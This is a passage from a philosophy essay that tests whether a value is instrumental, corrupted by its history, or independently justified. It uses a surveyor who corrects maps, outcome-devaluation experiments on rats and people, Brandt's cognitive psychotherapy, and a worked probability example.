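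Gómez-Emilsson (2017) gives a much grander version in *The Universal Plot*, written for the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness. He describes ethics as a struggle between consciousness and "pure replicators", intelligences that don't care how their own or anyone else's experiences feel and put all their energy into surviving and copying themselves. He thinks our genes are presumably pure replicators, but we are not, because we recognise the value of conscious experience. He worries that future selection pressures could favour minds that suffer continually, if suffering helped them reproduce.

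This worry is reasonable, and a critic of hedonism can share it. But Gómez-Emilsson also holds that people are always motivated by pleasure and pain, even when they think otherwise. He thinks we mistakenly credit outside things with the goodness of our own feelings, as when we say that ice cream is great instead of saying that we feel good when we eat it. He would presumably say that the woman makes this mistake about the painting.

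This is one of his seven background assumptions, not something he derives from his account of replicators. He presents the seven together because they support one another and because he doesn't think people can derive them individually from current ways of thinking. A reader who doubts that the woman wants a pleasant feeling will find little in the replicator account to change their mind.

Gómez-Emilsson doesn't treat an origin among replicators as discrediting a value, either. He says that minds capable of love, creative thought and philosophy arose as a side effect of selection among selfish genes, and he is glad they did. If that origin doesn't count against our concern for experience, it can't by itself count against the father's love or the boat restorer's pride.

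His contrast also leaves out many values. Someone can care about things other than experience without being indifferent to suffering or devoted to making copies of herself. The woman minds when people are in pain and also hopes the painting will last. Her hope is a poor replicator, since it doesn't require her to persuade anyone else to share it.

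## Tests for telling the diagnoses apart

A retired surveyor spends his Saturdays correcting old parish maps. When he finds a stream on the wrong side of a hedge, he checks the deeds, redraws the stream and files the new sheet in an archive that hardly anyone visits. If you ask him why he bothers, he says a map ought to be right.

He may be mistaken about himself. Perhaps he does it for the satisfaction of the work and would lose interest without it. His father used to tear up his homework over a single slip, which may have frightened him into hating errors. Or he may be right that accuracy is worth caring about. He could try to find out with two tests. In the removal test, he sets aside the benefits of an accurate map and checks whether he still wants one. In the history test, he learns how he came to want an accurate map and checks whether he still does.

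### Taking the benefits away

In *Intrinsic Values*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Greenberg (2018) describes an intrinsic value as something we would go on valuing even if it caused nothing else. He asks the audience to imagine hyperinflation so severe that banknotes buy nothing. Most people would then see no value in the notes, which suggests that they only ever valued money for its effects. But if someone has a wonderfully enjoyable experience, it would be odd to ask what she got out of it.

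For the dispute about wellbeing, we need to remove only the effects on experience:

1. List everything the thing does for anybody's experience, including your own.
2. Imagine that it does none of this, and that everything else about it stays the same.
3. Ask whether you still want it.

This test leaves the thing being valued in the ordinary world, whereas Moore's isolation test imagines it existing entirely alone. The surveyor has to set aside his pleasure in the work, his chats with the archivist, and the chance that a walker will one day use the map. He therefore supposes that he will forget by tonight that he corrected the sheet, that he would have enjoyed watching cricket just as much, and that the archive will stay locked until it burns down. If he no longer sees any reason to correct the stream's position, he was after the benefits. If he still wants it in the right place, he probably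 doesn't value accuracy only as a means to a pleasant Saturday.

Greenberg warns that people easily overlook something when they imagine the removal. Someone wondering whether he values a pile of gold coins for its own sake may remember that he can't use it to buy a pirate ship or make himself king, but still assume he could turn it into a statue of himself. He then thinks he values the gold for its own sake, when he only wants the statue. The surveyor would make the same mistake if he still pictured himself walking home pleased with the day's work.

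People can also make the opposite mistake and describe something they value for its own sake as a means. Greenberg has heard people say they do fun things to avoid burning out, and he doesn't believe them. He thinks they have come to regard only one or two values as respectable, so they describe their other values as means to those. He seems to have done something similar himself. After reading some philosophy, he decided that, apart from himself and the people close to him, he cared only about the happiness and suffering of conscious beings. He later concluded that he had misdescribed his own mind and also cared about people believing true things. A convinced hedonist who takes the removal test may likewise report what he thinks he ought to want.

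One of Greenberg's thought experiments makes the benefit very small instead of removing it. In one world, everybody has 30 units of happiness because a machine convinces them that they are winning the Nobel Prize every second. In the other, everybody has 29.9 units and fairly accurate beliefs. The difference is only 0.1 units, so anyone who cares even a little about accurate beliefs should prefer the second world. Some of the audience did vote against the machine. But winning a prize every second sounds unbearable, which makes it hard to believe that people in the first world have 30 units of happiness.

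Greenberg also ran a survey about 60 possible intrinsic values. In his American sample, 74% of people counted their own happiness as an intrinsic value, and 57% counted people's freedom to pursue what they choose. Effective altruists stood out only for caring more about happiness and suffering, yet 44% of them counted believing true things as an intrinsic value. Greenberg tried to screen out people who had misunderstood the question, but he told his audience to treat the figures with great caution. Someone may tick "freedom" because she assumes that free people are happier, and her answer doesn't show whether she imagined freedom without the happiness.

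### Rats that keep pressing

Psychologists run a version of the removal test as an experiment called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to work for a reward, make the reward worthless to it, and see whether the animal keeps working.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the others an aversion to the free food, by pairing that food with an injection that made them ill. When the rats could press the lever again, it no longer delivered food. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

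No food came out, so the rats could not have learned from pressing that it now led to something nasty. They must have remembered which food the lever produced and taken into account that they no longer wanted it, which means they had been pressing to get the food.

Adams reported in 1982 that long training can change this. After such training, his rats kept pressing the lever for food he had made repellent to them. Psychologists call an action a habit when it no longer depends on whether the animal wants the result. We have no reason to think these rats valued the food, or the pressing, for its own sake. The lever apparently triggered the pressing automatically.

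One problem with the removal test is that a person might pass it merely out of habit. After forty years of checking boundaries, the surveyor may feel an urge to correct the position of a stream on a map that nobody will see, much as people reach for the light switch during a power cut.

Long training doesn't always produce habits, even in rats. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) rewarded rats according to how many times they pressed, and found that the rats still took the food's value into account after extended training. The review *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many other studies have found no habit after long training.

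### Five failures with people

Until 2018, only one published experiment had found that longer training made people less sensitive to the value of what they were working for. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five failed attempts to produce the effect.

| Participants | What they did | Shorter and longer training | How the researchers removed the value |
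|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Pressed a foot pedal to prevent a shock to the wrist | 2 or 33 trials for each signal | Disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| 72 | Pressed a foot pedal to prevent a loud noise in one ear | 4, 48 or 96 trials for each signal | Took away one earpiece |
| 43 | Pressed a key to win coins in a computer game | 32 and 160 trials for each picture | Announced that some coins now cost points |
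| 64 | Pressed a key to earn M&Ms or corn chips | One day or three, averaging 1,897 and 8,642 presses | Let them eat one snack until they wanted no more |
| 51 | Pressed a key to earn M&Ms or popcorn | One day or three, averaging 2,105 and 11,407 presses | Let them eat one snack until they wanted no more |

In all five experiments, people pressed less for an outcome that had lost its value. In the shock experiment, they pressed 74% less to protect the disconnected wrist and only 2% less to protect the other. Longer training didn't reliably weaken this effect in any of the experiments. The noise experiment came closest to showing a difference between the groups, but there the people with 96 trials were no less flexible than those with four.

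These results make it less likely that mere repetition explains why someone passes the removal test, but they don't rule it out. In all five experiments people still pressed somewhat for the worthless thing, especially in the two with snacks, though longer training didn't increase this. De Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy adults may form habits and then override them, or that the training was too short. They cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, and some took as many as 254. The surveyor has had forty years, so a habit could have formed even if the experiments' training was too short to produce one.

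A later study, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, reports success in inducing habits with a phone game. Players who trained longer were less likely to adjust when the reward lost its value. But the most engaged players were more likely to adjust, even though they had trained more and won more. If the same is true outside the game, being absorbed in an activity doesn't indicate that it has become a habit.

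De Wit and colleagues also describe a field experiment with stale popcorn. The strength of people's habit of eating popcorn at the cinema affected how much they ate there, but not how much they ate in a meeting room. Similarly, the surveyor could take the removal test on holiday, with no maps or pencils nearby. If he wants the stream moved only when the sheet is in front of him, he is probably acting from habit.

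### When the benefit is still there

People who still want the result of an action can look as if they are acting from habit. For example, participants who have eaten all the M&Ms they can manage may keep pressing the button because they would like more later.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tried to avoid this problem by using money. Their 107 students pressed keys to collect diamonds and gold bars, both of which added to a cash payment. After either two or twelve blocks of training, a message announced that one of the two items would now reduce their payment. Again, longer training did not make the students less flexible. The researchers classed 71 students as having adjusted their behaviour strongly and 36 as having adjusted it less. The 36 also rated the money-losing item as more pleasant than the others did. The researchers think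 some of the 36 had misunderstood the message and were deliberately collecting an item they still believed was worth having.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed two earlier experiments with snacks. The correlations were modest (0.32 in their own data, 0.20 and 0.28 in the earlier data), and they hadn't planned these analyses. Confusion may therefore explain only some of the apparent habits. But these participants seem to have made the same kind of mistake as the man with the gold coins, who forgot to remove the statue.

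People may also respond less to being told that a thing has lost its value than to finding out by experience. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes several experiments in which rats worked for a sugar solution and then became ill once. They later worked less for the sugar only if they had tasted it again and discovered that it now disgusted them. But the psychologist Robert Rescorla found that his rats worked less without tasting it again.

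Balleine and colleagues think the disagreement may depend on how close the action is to the reward. They trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row to get sugar, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After the illness, the rats did less of the second action whether or not they had tasted the sugar again, but they did less of the first only if they had tasted it.

People differ from rats, but the comparison suggests why the surveyor might misjudge what he would want if the work gave him no pleasure. He would learn more from seeing whether he chose to finish the sheet on a wet Saturday when the work actually bored him.

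Even a real loss of the benefit can go unnoticed for a long time. In Greenberg's example of a "value trap", a man goes into finance because he values his independence and associates having little money with having little independence. He realises only after thirty years of overwork that he has given up his independence, long after the job stopped serving its purpose.

### A sincere attachment may still owe its justification to happiness

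The removal test works best against the claim that a person wants something only as a means. It is much weaker against the careful version of the instrumental diagnosis, in which the person wants the thing for its own sake but only wellbeing justifies wanting it. Railton's sophisticated hedonist would pass the test, and on Silverstein's account, so would people who have learned to want the truth.

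To test the careful version, the surveyor would have to remove more. He could imagine that caring about accuracy had never made anyone's life better, his own or map users', and ask whether it would still make sense to care. He may well say that it would, but a hedonist will reply that he is only rejecting the dependence thesis, as everyone already knew he did. The expanded test asks him the disputed question directly, so his answer isn't independent evidence about it.

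### Going over the history

The American moral philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a way of criticising desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called it cognitive psychotherapy, although it doesn't need a therapist. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the times when they could make a difference. Nobody may try to influence him with praise, rewards or moral language. Brandt called a desire irrational if it would not survive this process.

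He listed four kinds of mistaken desire:

1. Some desires depend on false beliefs. A student might want to be a barrister because she thinks that barristers spend nearly all their time in court.
2. People pick up some desires and aversions from their parents or their culture, although experience of the thing itself would never have produced them. A boy whose family sneers at manual work may dread becoming a plumber.
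3. Some come from an untypical example, as when a child whom one dog has bitten grows up disliking all dogs.
4. Early deprivation can make a desire much too strong. A woman who often went hungry as a girl may still be hoarding tins of food at eighty.

The history test applies Brandt's method to what caused a value:

1. Find out as much as you can about how you came to have the value.
2. Go over the story vividly on several occasions, without anyone praising or shaming you.
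3. Ask whether you still have the value, and whether you are willing to keep it.

This is a way of carrying out the disowning test. Unlike Elster's reversal test, which changes a person's options, it changes what he knows. It also goes further than asking whether he endorses or enjoys the value today, since he may do both without knowing where it came from.

The surveyor might ask his sister what their father was like and spend some evenings remembering the torn homework. He may notice that his stomach tightens whenever he finds an error on a map. If he stops caring about the maps over the next few months, fear was probably sustaining his concern. But the fear may fade and leave him still wanting the stream drawn in the right place. In that case, his fear of his father explains how he came to care about accuracy but not why he still does.

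He should repeat the exercise because one evening's answer is unreliable. Greenberg thinks people's values really change as they reflect on them, and that what someone ate for breakfast may also influence the answer.

Dwelling on facts can also change a desire without correcting any mistake. If you spend a dinner party vividly picturing what is happening in everyone's stomach, you may lose your wish to eat with friends. Those facts are true and relevant to dinner, but nobody would conclude that the wish was irrational.

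The main objection is that a deep-seated error may survive Brandt's therapy. Suppose the woman who hoards tins knows why she does it. She has pictured the well-stocked supermarket across the road hundreds of times, and she still wants a full cellar. Her desire belongs on Brandt's list of mistakes, but because it has survived the therapy, his definition doesn't count it as irrational. Brandt accepted this consequence. Many readers will think instead that her desire is still a mistake, left over from when she was hungry.

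Asking whether she is willing to keep the desire helps a little. If she would be glad to lose it, she fails the history test even though the desire persists. But she may pass the test because she judges the desire by what her childhood taught her, like the wife who learned to eat last.

The test also leaves out causes that a person never discovers. When someone asked Greenberg whether his values came from natural selection or from culture, he said both had probably influenced them and he wished he had a better answer. The surveyor may learn all about his father without discovering what made him a fussy child.

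### An example with invented numbers

We can combine the two tests with arithmetic, using invented numbers. Suppose the surveyor's concern for accuracy is instrumental, corrupted by his father's treatment, or independently justified. Only one of these explanations is true, and we start by thinking them equally likely.

If the concern is instrumental, he will probably lose interest once he imagines the benefits gone, so let his chance of passing the removal test be 0.1. If his father frightened him into hating errors, he will hate them even on a map nobody sees, so let the chance be 0.8. Let it also be 0.8 if the concern is independently justified.

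If he passes, we update the probability of each explanation by multiplying its starting probability by the chance of passing under it, then dividing by the total for all three. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out, and the instrumental explanation falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.8), or about 0.06. The other two each rise to about 0.47. If he fails, the instrumental explanation rises to about 0.69.

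Next he takes the history test. Let his chance of passing be 0.2 if the concern is corrupted and 0.8 otherwise, since a man who corrects maps because he enjoys it has nothing embarrassing to discover. If he passes again, the results are:

| Explanation | At the start | After passing the removal test | After passing both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Corrupted | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
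| Independently justified | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The encouraging figure of 0.73 for the surveyor depends on several assumptions. Suppose his father also taught him that harsh fathers raise careful men. He may go over the whole story and feel grateful. If this raises his chance of passing the history test from 0.2 to 0.8 when his value is corrupted, he is equally likely to pass under all three explanations. The second test then can't distinguish between them, and the probabilities stay at 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47.

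The calculation also uses the simple version of the instrumental diagnosis. On the careful version, he is about as likely to pass the removal test as anyone else. If we change that chance from 0.1 to 0.8 and keep the other inputs the same, the final probabilities are about 0.44 for instrumental, 0.11 for corrupted and 0.44 for independently justified.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that, under any one explanation, passing the first test doesn't make him more likely to pass the second. That may be false, because a man who likes to think of himself as high-minded might for that reason say in both tests that he would still care about accuracy.

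Finally, the three explanations may not cover every possibility. Suppose a second man wants the title of every parish map to have an even number of letters. He gets no pleasure from this and doesn't expect anyone to benefit. Nobody frightened or manipulated him into it, and he is happy to keep the value after reflecting on how he came to have it. He passes both tests, which shows that his value is stable and that he endorses it, but not that it is correct.

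If we add such a whim as a fourth explanation of the surveyor's concern, equally likely at the start and with a 0.8 chance of passing each test, the probability that his concern is independently justified falls from 0.73 to 0.42, the same as the probability that it is a whim. Repeating either test would not separate the two. Anyone who thinks accuracy is worth spending Saturdays on, but even-lettered titles are not, has to give a reason, perhaps that understanding the actual terrain is worth something. A hedonist will then ask what that understanding is worth if nobody ever looks at the map.
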